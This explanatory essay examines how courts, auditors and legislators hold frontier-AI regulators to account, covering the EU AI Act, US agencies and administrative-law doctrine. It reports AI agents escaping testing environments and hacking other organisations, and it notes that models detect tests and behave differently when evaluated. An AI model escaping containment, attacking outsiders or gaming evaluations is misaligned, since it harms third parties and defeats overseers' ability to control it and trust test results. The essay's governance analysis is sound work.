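# How regulators of frontier AI are held to account: courts, performance measures and political oversight

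## What it means to hold an AI regulator to account

Several governments now run public bodies that test, inspect or restrict the most capable AI models. Their decisions can greatly affect people who never deal with them. A regulator might delay a product that millions of people rely on, or clear a model that later helps someone break into a hospital's computers. Most of its staff are unelected, and they receive much of their information in confidence. Holding such a regulator to account means making it explain its actions to someone who can judge the explanation and act on that judgement. Courts, auditors and elected politicians all do this, using different procedures and different standards for judging a decision.

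The most capable general-purpose models of their time are usually called "frontier models". Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have mostly set thresholds based on the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

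### Accountability, transparency and control

People use the word "accountability" for almost any virtue in government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to a dustbin of good intentions. He wanted to know whether the European Union had the accountability deficits that its critics complained of, so he needed a narrower definition that an observer could check against the facts. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences.

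Suppose an agency orders a company to hold back a model. A legislative committee summons the agency's director, who hands over the test results and defends the order. The members ask questions, decide that the tests were too limited to support the order, and reduce the agency's budget. This example has every part of the accountability relationship Bovens describes. It would not if the director had been free to decline the summons, because the director would have had no obligation to explain the order.

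Scholars have disagreed over whether accountability requires sanctions. Bovens held that sanctions must be possible, even if the forum never uses them, but he defined them broadly enough to include a ruined reputation or having to answer in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose the sanctions itself. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot force an agency to change anything, but they expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. Similarly, a poor score on a performance measure has no effect on a regulator until somebody with power over it takes the score up.

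Transparency is weaker than accountability. An open agency gives a forum information, but nobody in particular has to read it, ask about it or respond to it. A regulator could publish every test it runs and still answer to no one. An agency can also give an account without informing the public, by showing classified results to a closed committee with power over its budget. This matters in frontier AI because so much of the information is secret.

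Control is broader than accountability. It includes orders, budgets and laws that steer an agency before it acts. A president who tells a regulator not to act against a particular model controls that regulator without holding it to account, because nobody has had to explain anything. Bovens treated accountability as retrospective but admitted that the line is thin in practice, since officials who expect an unpleasant hearing change their plans beforehand. The later paper *An Interactionist View of Accountability* accepts that a forum may watch an agency while it works, and that policy-makers anticipate having to answer for their decisions, but still treats accountability as basically retrospective. The distinction matters most for politicians, who can both control an agency and hold it to account, and often do both at once. The term "political oversight" usually covers both.

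### One decision, judged three ways

A public body in a democracy answers to many forums at once. Bovens counted at least five kinds (political, legal, administrative, professional and social) and noted that each applies its own criteria, so one forum may praise conduct that another criticizes. He called this the problem of many eyes.

"Public Administrative Theory and the Separation of Powers" (1983), by the American scholar David Rosenbloom, helps to explain why the criteria differ. Rosenbloom argued that thinking about public administration had grown from three separate roots. The managerial approach emphasizes efficiency, economy and effectiveness. The political approach emphasizes representing the public and responding to it through elected officials. The legal approach, which came from lawyers and judges, chiefly emphasizes fair procedure, individual rights and equal treatment. Rosenbloom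 traced these approaches to the executive, the legislature and the courts respectively, and doubted that anyone could merge them without offending values that Americans hold deeply. Part of the difficulty is that a single agency writes rules, enforces them and decides cases under them, while the US Constitution divides these functions among three branches.

The three ways of holding an AI regulator to account (legal review, performance measures and political oversight) follow Rosenbloom's scheme closely but not exactly. Rosenbloom later said that by "politics" he had meant policy-making and who gets what from it, not elections or partisanship, but oversight of a real agency involves plenty of both. A US president also fits the scheme awkwardly, being both an elected politician and the head of the executive, and so in some sense the chief manager. A president's dismissal of an agency's director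 is better counted as political oversight than as management. Rosenbloom designed the scheme around the US Constitution and was surprised when it spread abroad. In Brussels or London, it is more useful for sorting questions than for describing how government works.

Suppose a regulator delays a model's release by sixty days because tests suggest that the model can break into corporate networks, and the company sues. A judge will want to know whether the statute allows such a delay, whether the company had a fair chance to respond, and whether the regulator's reasons fit its evidence. Whether sixty days was the best length is mostly a question for an auditor rather than the judge. The auditor would ask whether the delay prevented any intrusions, what it cost, and whether thirty days would have done as well. A legislative committee may care less about the procedure or the figures than about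 whether voters want this trade between safety and speed, who bears the cost, and whether the director should keep the job.

These judgements can differ. The delay may be lawful but achieve nothing because a rival already sells a model with the same abilities. It may also be unlawful, even if it prevents attacks, because the legislature never gave the regulator the power to order it. Bovens thought legal accountability was the least ambiguous of his five types because courts apply detailed existing standards. That advantage is smaller for AI because the statutes are new and lawyers still dispute what they cover.

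### Who regulates frontier AI in December 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

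The EU AI Act is facing its first large test. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped from testing environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though on 4 December a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Commission's jurisdiction by mid-October. The opposing view is that a company can fail to assess risk properly during internal research.

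The United States has no equivalent. Its nearest body is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Older documents call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name matches an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", as described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The centre relies on companies agreeing to share their models and cannot block a release. The Commerce Department can enforce controls on exports, including advanced chips, but that power comes from statutes that Congress wrote for national security and foreign policy, not for licensing AI models at home.

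The rest of the federal arrangement is voluntary too. On 3 December administration officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies will do most of the compliance checking. Their commitments, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), include hiring an external auditor by the end of the year and having a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

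CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported in November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A director arrived in April and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been getting requests to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect it to bring prominence and perhaps money. In Bovens's terms, it would be at least the beginning of an account if the White House asked about findings the centre had already reached, but shaping those findings beforehand would be control, and doing so informally would leave little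 for anyone else to examine.

State governments fill part of the gap. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025 that will place an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models before and after release with the developers' agreement. It has far more money than CAISSI, but it cannot demand access to a model, stop a release or fine anyone.

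Courts have the most to review in Brussels and the state capitals, where officials can impose measures that a company may want overturned. A body that only tests and advises makes few such decisions and answers mainly to ministers, legislators and auditors. A weak or inattentive legislature therefore harms accountability more in London or Washington than it would where companies can sue. Even under a voluntary system, an unfavourable government test could do a company real damage, and the company might have no order to appeal against.

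### Why these bodies are hard to hold to account

All regulators know things that their overseers do not. This problem is worse in frontier AI, partly because there are so few companies to regulate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. With that many decisions, an auditor can look for patterns such as slow reviews, uneven treatment and devices that failed after approval. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated accountability under the FDA's device rules as strong, citing its public decision summaries, its database of adverse events and its power to order recalls. A frontier AI regulator, by contrast, may make a handful of major decisions a year about half a dozen companies. Each case is close to unique, and the people best able to judge the regulator's decision work for the company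 concerned or for its rivals.

Those companies also know more than the regulator does. The Commission's inquiries followed disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic made themselves, and its next step was to ask the two companies for details. A court or committee reviewing the Commission's work would be even further removed from the facts. Rost compared and rated six systems of AI governance, from sentencing software in US courts to voluntary commitments by frontier developers, and argued that the kind of opacity changes across that range. Sentencing software is hard to examine because its maker claims a trade secret, which a judge could order the maker to disclose. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even full access to a model and its training records may not show how it will act in use. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgements, and he concedes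 that his cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of younger institutions, but the problem with testing does not depend on those ratings. If a regulator cannot be sure what its own tests show, a court or committee reviewing its work has even less reliable evidence.

Much of the evidence is secret as well. Some of it has to be, since a detailed report on how a model finds security holes would help attackers, and companies have real trade secrets. But the US government also withholds information that is harder to justify keeping secret. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it withheld the document, the metrics and the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News,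 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. An overseer cannot tell whether a regulator applied its standard properly without knowing the standard. Sharing this information in a closed hearing would remove most of the justification for withholding it from overseers.

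Secrecy also hides who made a decision. Bovens wrote of a "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot find the person answerable for it. CAISSI is part of an institute within a department, and its staff may now also be reporting to the White House. If a finding came out weaker than the tests warranted, a committee might have trouble learning who had weakened it.

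The process is also slow. The hacking episodes became public in the summer, the Commission asked its questions in October, and formal proceedings may not open until January. Any court case over the outcome would come later, when the companies may have replaced the models and the regulator may have replaced its tests. The people change too, and a committee that wants to ask CAISSI about its work in the spring will be questioning an acting director.

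The last difficulty is that the worst harms are rare and very large. Nobody can judge how well an AI regulator prevents catastrophes in the way they can judge car safety officials, who crash cars into walls and publish the results, and whose tests can soon be checked against accidents on the road. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and a careless one lets it rise to 2%. Ten years without a catastrophe would occur about 90% of the time under the careful regulator and 82% under the careless one. An auditor who began by thinking the two equally likely to be in charge would, after ten such years, be about 53% confident that it was the careful one.

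In the meantime, complaints give a one-sided picture. A company whose model the regulator holds back knows what it has lost and can hire lawyers to complain, but the people protected by the delay will never find out. Studying smaller incidents, like this summer's, is more informative than waiting for a disaster, if companies report them. Where incidents provide too little evidence, a forum has to examine how the regulator reached its decisions, looking at what it tested, what it was told and whether its reasons are sound, a kind of review with which courts have the longest experience.

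## How US courts review an agency's decisions

Federal courts review most federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The act covers nearly every federal agency, so it would also cover a new federal AI regulator unless Congress made an exemption. State courts review the decisions of state bodies, such as the office New York plans to put inside its financial regulator, under state law.

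No federal agency has a standing power to decide what precautions developers must take before releasing a model, so this section uses an invented rule to show how a challenge works. In this example, Congress requires every frontier developer to keep an "adequate safety framework", a written plan for testing its models and deciding whether to release them, and tells an agency to enforce this. The agency issues a rule defining "adequate". Under the rule, an outside evaluator must test each model's hacking ability before release, and the developer must hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. One developer thinks the threshold is too strict, while a group of hospitals thinks it is too lax and will lead to more computer break-ins.

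### Getting into court

Anyone suing in federal court needs "standing", which under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy. The developer easily meets this test because the rule costs it money and may keep a product off the market. The hospitals have to show that the lax threshold makes an attack on them substantially more likely. That depends on which models developers will release, what criminals will do with them, and whether the criminals could have used another model anyway. Courts distrust claims that rest on so many guesses. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors lacked standing to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's relaxed rules for the abortion pill mifepristone. The rules did not require the doctors to do anything, and the injuries they predicted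 depended on too many other people's choices.

An increased risk of harm is sometimes enough to let a group sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies, let an environmental group contest an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide. An expert had estimated that the rule would give about one person in 200,000 skin cancer over a lifetime. The group had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two to four of them to get it. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for break-ins at hospitals, let alone for a catastrophe. Hospitals that criminals had already attacked with a similar model would have a better case for being allowed to sue than the general public.

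State governments can get into court more easily. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) describes how state attorneys general from the party opposed to the president now regularly join forces to sue federal agencies. They could represent people exposed to a risk that an agency has neglected, although their willingness to do so may depend on who is president.

The challenger also needs a final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court held that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A published rule qualifies, but a draft rule does not, and a letter in which the agency tells a developer that its framework looks weak may not either. The developer can usually challenge a published rule without first breaking it. The usual time limit is six years, and the Court held in *Corner Post* (2024) that it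 runs from the plaintiff's injury, not from the rule's publication, so a company founded in 2035 could challenge a rule from 2027.

### The record, the grounds and the remedies

Section 706 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires the court to review "the whole record", or the parts that the parties cite. This is essentially the file of studies, test results and public comments that the agency had when it decided, so the judge does not hold a trial to find the right threshold. The agency must also defend the rule with the reasons it gave at the time, not with better ones that its lawyers think of during the lawsuit.

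Before issuing a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments. Courts expect the proposal to disclose the supporting data. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) reports that they reject proposals that fail to identify every study on which the agency later relies. This requirement is awkward for a rule about hacking, since the best evidence for a threshold may be a demonstration of exactly how a model broke into a network. A court can protect some secrets by restricting who reads them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recommends this for the trade secrets of companies that sell AI systems to the government. Restricted access would also let the judge and the parties' experts examine the evidence for a hacking rule, but outsiders still could not comment on tests they had never seen.

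Section 706 requires the court to set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's statutory powers, violates the Constitution, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The court also considers whether "substantial evidence" supports the decision, but mainly after formal hearings. It disregards mistakes that made no difference.

While the case is pending, the court can suspend the rule to prevent irreparable injury. If the developer wins, the court may cancel the rule or send it back to the agency while leaving it in force. Judges usually choose by weighing the seriousness of the error against the disruption that cancelling would cause. They do not write a better threshold, and the agency may be able to reissue the same one with better reasons.

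### Checking the agency's reasons

The leading case on arbitrary decisions concerned car safety. In 1977 the US Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cancelled the order before it took effect. Carmakers planned to fit about 99% of cars with automatic belts that owners could easily detach, so the agency no longer expected the requirement to improve safety much.

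Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) all nine justices found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. Five of them also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. It had not allowed for the fact that an automatic belt stays fastened until somebody detaches it, while a driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip.

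The Court said that a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to count as expert judgement. The developer could win by showing that the agency ignored comments about a hacking test that gives very different scores when repeated, or that it never considered allowing release with extra safeguards. It would lose if it argued only that a higher threshold would be wiser. The same legal standard would apply if a later administration repealed the threshold.

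Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Court had deferred much more to an agency's scientific prediction in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear wastes would cause no significant environmental harm once in permanent storage, although no permanent storage site existed yet. The justices upheld this without dissent. The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why the assumption was reasonable for its limited purpose, and it was making predictions at the "frontiers of science", where a court should generally be "at its most deferential".

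An agency makes that kind of prediction when it forecasts that models above a certain score could help criminals hack into hospitals. It would be wise to admit how uncertain the forecast is, as the Commission did. It should expect less deference on simpler matters, because a judge who knows little about AI can still check whether the evaluator ran the test as described and whether the agency answered a serious objection to it.

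Recent decisions make it hard to predict how much deference an agency will get. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned an EPA pollution rule designed for 23 states. After courts suspended the rule in 12 of them, opponents argued that the agency had not explained why the rule would still be cost-effective in the other 11, and the Supreme Court agreed. Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2023 to 2025, thinks that the EPA did explain this and that the Court dismissed the explanation. But a year later, in a case about a railway, the Court told judges to give "substantial" deference to agencies' choices about the scope of an environmental study.

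Agencies have adapted to the risk that a court will strike down part of a rule. Revesz found that under President Biden they wrote far more explanations of how the rest of a rule could work without that part. The AI agency could likewise explain why outside testing would be useful even without the threshold.

### Deciding what the statute means

The developer might also argue that Congress never allowed the agency to set a threshold. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts in such disputes accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended that practice. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's reading persuasive.

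*Loper Bright* may still leave an agency some discretion to define "adequate". The Court accepted that Congress sometimes leaves an agency to define a term or fill in details, and it gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that allow some flexibility. If "adequate" is such a word, the judge would decide how far the agency's discretion extends and then examine its reasons under *State Farm*. The discretion would still have limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that the EPA could not decide whether regulating power plants was "appropriate" without considering the cost. A definition of "adequate" that ignored the cost of outside testing could fail for a similar reason.

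The agency would be more likely to lose in court if it stretched the law's scope. Suppose Congress required frameworks for models that a company "releases", and the agency also demanded them for models used only internally. Whether internal use counts as a release is a question about the statute's meaning, so a court would give limited weight to the agency's technical knowledge. Lawyers are already having a similar argument in Europe about the agents that escaped during testing.

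When an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, judges may require clear authorisation from Congress, not just the best reading of the statute. The Supreme Court applied this "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan to cut emissions by shifting electricity generation away from coal. Some lawyers whom Revesz cites read the decision more narrowly, as applying only when the agency also claims to have found an unheralded power in an old statute and that power would transform its authority. On that reading the hypothetical rule is fairly safe, because it carries out a new law about frontier models. The Commerce Department would have a harder time defending a claim that its export-control powers let it approve safety frameworks for models sold in the US.

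The AI Now Institute, a research group that supports tighter regulation of AI companies, has advised legislators to give any new AI agency explicit power to interpret ambiguities in its statute and to resolve major questions. The advice about ambiguities follows from *Loper Bright*. A general clause about major questions seems less dependable, because a sceptical court could still require the statute to name the particular power, such as the power to hold back a model. The institute's staff also warned that a court might find such a broad grant of power unconstitutional. That risk has probably fallen since the Supreme Court declined in 2025 to revive strict limits on what Congress may delegate.

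### When the agency does nothing

If a developer ignored the rule and the agency let it, the hospitals would have difficulty challenging the agency even if they had standing, because of *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). In that case, prisoners on death row had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose for which it had never approved them. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that agencies have to choose how to spend limited resources, and that an agency usually isn't coercing anybody when it declines to act. But the company it leaves alone may still be putting people in danger. Congress can overcome the presumption by writing standards for when the agency must act.

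The APA also lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Environmentalists relied on this clause in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), arguing that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that a court can order an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires. A duty to keep frontier models safe would be too general to enforce this way. A court could enforce a duty to approve or reject each framework within 90 days, but it could not order the agency to reject one.

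Courts mostly judge whether a delay is unreasonable by using factors that the D.C. Circuit listed in a 1984 telecommunications case. Judges consider whether the agency's pace follows some "rule of reason", whether Congress set a timetable, and whether health is at stake or only money. They also consider who suffers from the delay and what other work the agency would have to postpone. A court can find a delay unreasonable even if the agency did not act in bad faith. The danger to patients would strengthen the hospitals' case, but the agency would have a better defense if its staff was small and had other urgent work.

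Successful claims that an agency has acted too slowly tend to follow very long delays. In 2017 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to propose new lead standards within 90 days. The agency had agreed to work on them eight years earlier, a delay about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

The hospitals' best option might be to petition the agency for a stricter threshold. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and found its reasons inadequate. But the plaintiff in that case was a state, which made standing easier to establish, and the Court described review of such refusals as extremely limited.

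### Voluntary testing

Companies and the public can challenge even less of the federal testing centre's work in court. Its tests are voluntary and its findings are not binding, so if it ran a poor test or was lenient with a favoured company, a judge would probably find no final agency action to review.

In 1993 the EPA published a report that classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. Tobacco companies persuaded a trial judge to annul much of the report in 1998, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2002. It ruled that courts could not review the report under the APA because the report had no direct legal consequences. A developer whose model did badly in a government test would probably face the same obstacle.

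The White House accord is even harder to challenge in court, because the APA does not apply to the president. Courts would have more to review if officials attached consequences to test results, for example by stopping a company from selling a model or barring agencies from buying it. Journalists could also sue for the government's unpublished testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The law exempts trade secrets and classified material, and a journalist who won would get the document but no ruling on whether the centre had tested properly.

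### Does judicial review make agencies slow and timid?

Many American legal scholars think that courts have made rulemaking far too difficult. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) is the classic statement of this view and popularised the term "ossification". An agency that expects judges to examine its reasoning closely will spend years collecting studies and preparing answers to every objection. McGarity argued that agencies therefore issue some rules late, abandon others, never begin many that the public needs, and make policy in less open ways instead. White House review and demands from Congress add to the burden.

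NHTSA, the agency that lost *State Farm*, is a standard example of a regulator that largely stopped writing new rules and concentrated on recalling defective products, in its case cars. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites research by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst which found that the agency lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about recalls. An AI regulator that made the same shift would deal with dangerous models after their release instead of setting conditions beforehand.

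One agency's history cannot show how common the problem is, so Yackee and Yackee searched for every rule that the Interior Department proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. Interior suited the study because its main agencies existed throughout the period and regulate many different things, from mining to endangered species. The study compares the years through 1975 with the years after, since rulemaking became much harder around then, according to the ossification literature. The EPA opened only in 1970, so its record before the dividing date was too short.

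| Interior Department rules | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Time needed to issue 90% of final rules | about one year | about two years |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, excluding the early 1950s, when it made little use of the public comment procedure. Much of the increase came from the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The increase is good evidence that an agency can issue many rules under close judicial review, but it probably reflects how much work Congress assigned.

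Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was fairly weak. They seem to be right about the number of rules, but their figures on speed are less reassuring, since the share of rules finished within 200 days fell by half. They called the pace relatively quick because McGarity had treated one to two years as normal in the 1960s and complained of rules that took five. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of courts from that of White House review, which grew during the same years.

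Pierce replied that they had studied the wrong rules. He argued that the problem is ossification of the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects, and that nobody claims routine rules have ossified. He also thought they had started measuring too late, because an agency does much of its work before it publishes a proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and colleagues found that the agency spent about four years preparing a proposal and another year and a half finishing the rule. At that ratio, an Interior rule that took two years from proposal to completion would have taken over seven in all. This estimate is shaky, because the EPA rules limited toxic air pollution and probably needed more preparation than most of Interior's. Pierce also admitted that nobody had systematically measured how long the most important rules take.

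Other studies mostly find less delay than the critics expect. Cary Coglianese reviewed several of them in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). In an earlier paper, the Yackees studied 14,495 federal rules begun between 1988 and 2006 and estimated that agencies finished most of them well within two years. Rules that went through White House review generally moved faster, perhaps because agencies paid them more attention. That paper tested White House review and similar procedures, so it is only indirect evidence about courts. William Jordan's study of 71 cases in which judges sent rules back to agencies is more direct evidence. It found that judicial review had not significantly impeded the agencies' goals, though it could not count the rules that agencies were afraid to propose.

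The newest evidence comes from a survey of 1,460 leaders of state agencies. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) found that these agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly. This is mildly encouraging for states that want to regulate AI, although the leaders were describing their own agencies.

A federal AI regulator's work would resemble Pierce's difficult cases more than most of what the Interior Department does. The regulator would issue a few important rules, and the companies affected could afford to challenge every one. Caputo gives the example of the EPA's limit on fine particles in the air, a single number whose 2024 revision took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. The hacking threshold is also a single number, and the test behind it could be obsolete in three years.

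Agencies can adapt to hostile courts without becoming timid. Revesz found that in the last two years of the Biden administration, agencies adjusted their methods, for example by discussing similar earlier regulations at greater length when they issued a new one. This helps show that a claimed power is not unheralded, but a new AI regulator would have few earlier regulations to cite.

### Who should check the technical evidence?

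Judges have argued for decades about how much science they need to understand. In the 1970s Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit wanted courts to make sure agencies followed a careful process, while Judge Harold Leventhal thought judges should learn enough to examine the technical substance. Few judges have time for Leventhal's approach. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, as admitting during the deliberations that when he got confused, he went with the agency.

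Caputo proposes that courts rely on audits instead, which he calls "deference to audit". An agency would keep a file on each AI system it uses, covering the system's purpose, data, accuracy, weaknesses and later changes, and would have independent experts check whether it had met set standards. If it had, the court would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a particular flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed. The idea is that a judge can tell whether an agency tested a pollution model properly, even without being able to tell whether the model has the right parameters.

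He designed this for agencies' own use of AI, for instance in deciding claims for disability benefits, and not for regulators that judge companies' models. It would apply directly to the invented case if the agency used an AI system to grade safety frameworks. If it were extended to the hacking test, a judge could ask a manageable question: whether independent specialists had repeated the test and got similar scores. However, an auditor of a benefits system can compare the system's decisions with those of careful human examiners, and there is no such check on how dangerous an unreleased model would be. Models that recognise when they are being tested might also behave well for the auditor.

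Finding an independent auditor could also be difficult. Caputo suggests that the federal testing centre could do some of the work, but it could not credibly audit tests it had run itself. He acknowledges that audits could become another layer of procedure, but argues that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions. A regulator that makes only a few decisions a year would save less this way. Caputo also concedes that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems.

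The *EXPERTS Act of 2025*, a bill that Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in November 2025, would penalise false submissions to agencies, set deadlines for rulemaking and change the rules on judicial deference, according to the summary on congress.wiki (2025). The penalties could be valuable where a regulator learns most of what it knows from the companies it regulates.

Bernstein (2025), in *Judicial Accountability*, questions whether courts deserve so much authority over agencies. She argues that an agency can see what its rule does and revise it, while judges have no regular way to learn the effects of their rulings. She proposes that Congress create an office to track how court decisions affect policy and report back to judges. If a court had cancelled the hacking threshold, such an office could find out which models companies then released and whether criminals used them. However, her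 comparison is about what agencies can do, and they may still choose not to learn from their mistakes.

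## How EU courts review the Commission's decisions on AI models

The European Commission investigates AI companies, decides whether they have broken the AI Act and sets the penalty. It needs a judge's approval only for some inspections. Companies can challenge its decisions at the EU's courts in Luxembourg. The General Court hears the case first, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

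### The Commission's powers

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from a provider (Article 91) and to evaluate a model, with independent experts if it wishes (Article 92). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the provider may have to give access to the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and everything its own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests.

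Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then tell a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is more drastic but need only be "necessary and appropriate", so a company could argue that withdrawal must require at least as much evidence. The company could also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

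The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. In each case, it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

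In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the AI Office's role to many of the AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. For these systems, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU and seal its records. Some countries require permission from a national judge, who may check only that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive. Only the EU courts can rule whether the decision to inspect is lawful.

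### What the Commission must do before it decides

Suppose tests show a model can break into hospital networks. The Commission wants to fine the provider for failing to reduce this risk, and to take the model off the EU market.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file in full if they promise not to share it, even with the provider. That would let them check secret hacking tests. But they have no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or of its scientific panel of independent experts, which advises it on AI risks.

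Article 94 applies the safeguards of EU product safety law to the withdrawal. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

The Commission must also give reasons for its decisions, under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's 2011 demand for information from the cement maker HeidelbergCement. The questions were long and detailed, but the Commission had described the suspected offence so vaguely that the company could not tell why the Commission needed the answers. An AI company could raise the same objection to a demand for a model's weights if the Commission did not explain which risk it was investigating.

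### Taking the decision to court

A company has about two months to ask the court to annul a Commission decision under Article 263 TFEU. The company can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or used its powers for an improper purpose.

EU courts will review a Commission decision only if it has binding legal effects. In 2021 the General Court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the opening of an antitrust investigation, because opening one did not change the company's legal position. AI companies will probably have to wait for a binding demand, an order or a fine before they can go to court.

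Other people have much more trouble bringing a case. Unless a decision is addressed to them, they usually have to show that it concerns them "directly and individually", meaning that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. The more people a decision endangers, the harder this is to show. In 1998 the Court of Justice held that Greenpeace and residents of the Canary Islands could not challenge EU funding for two power stations there. The hospitals in the American example would face the same obstacle if the Commission cleared a dangerous model.

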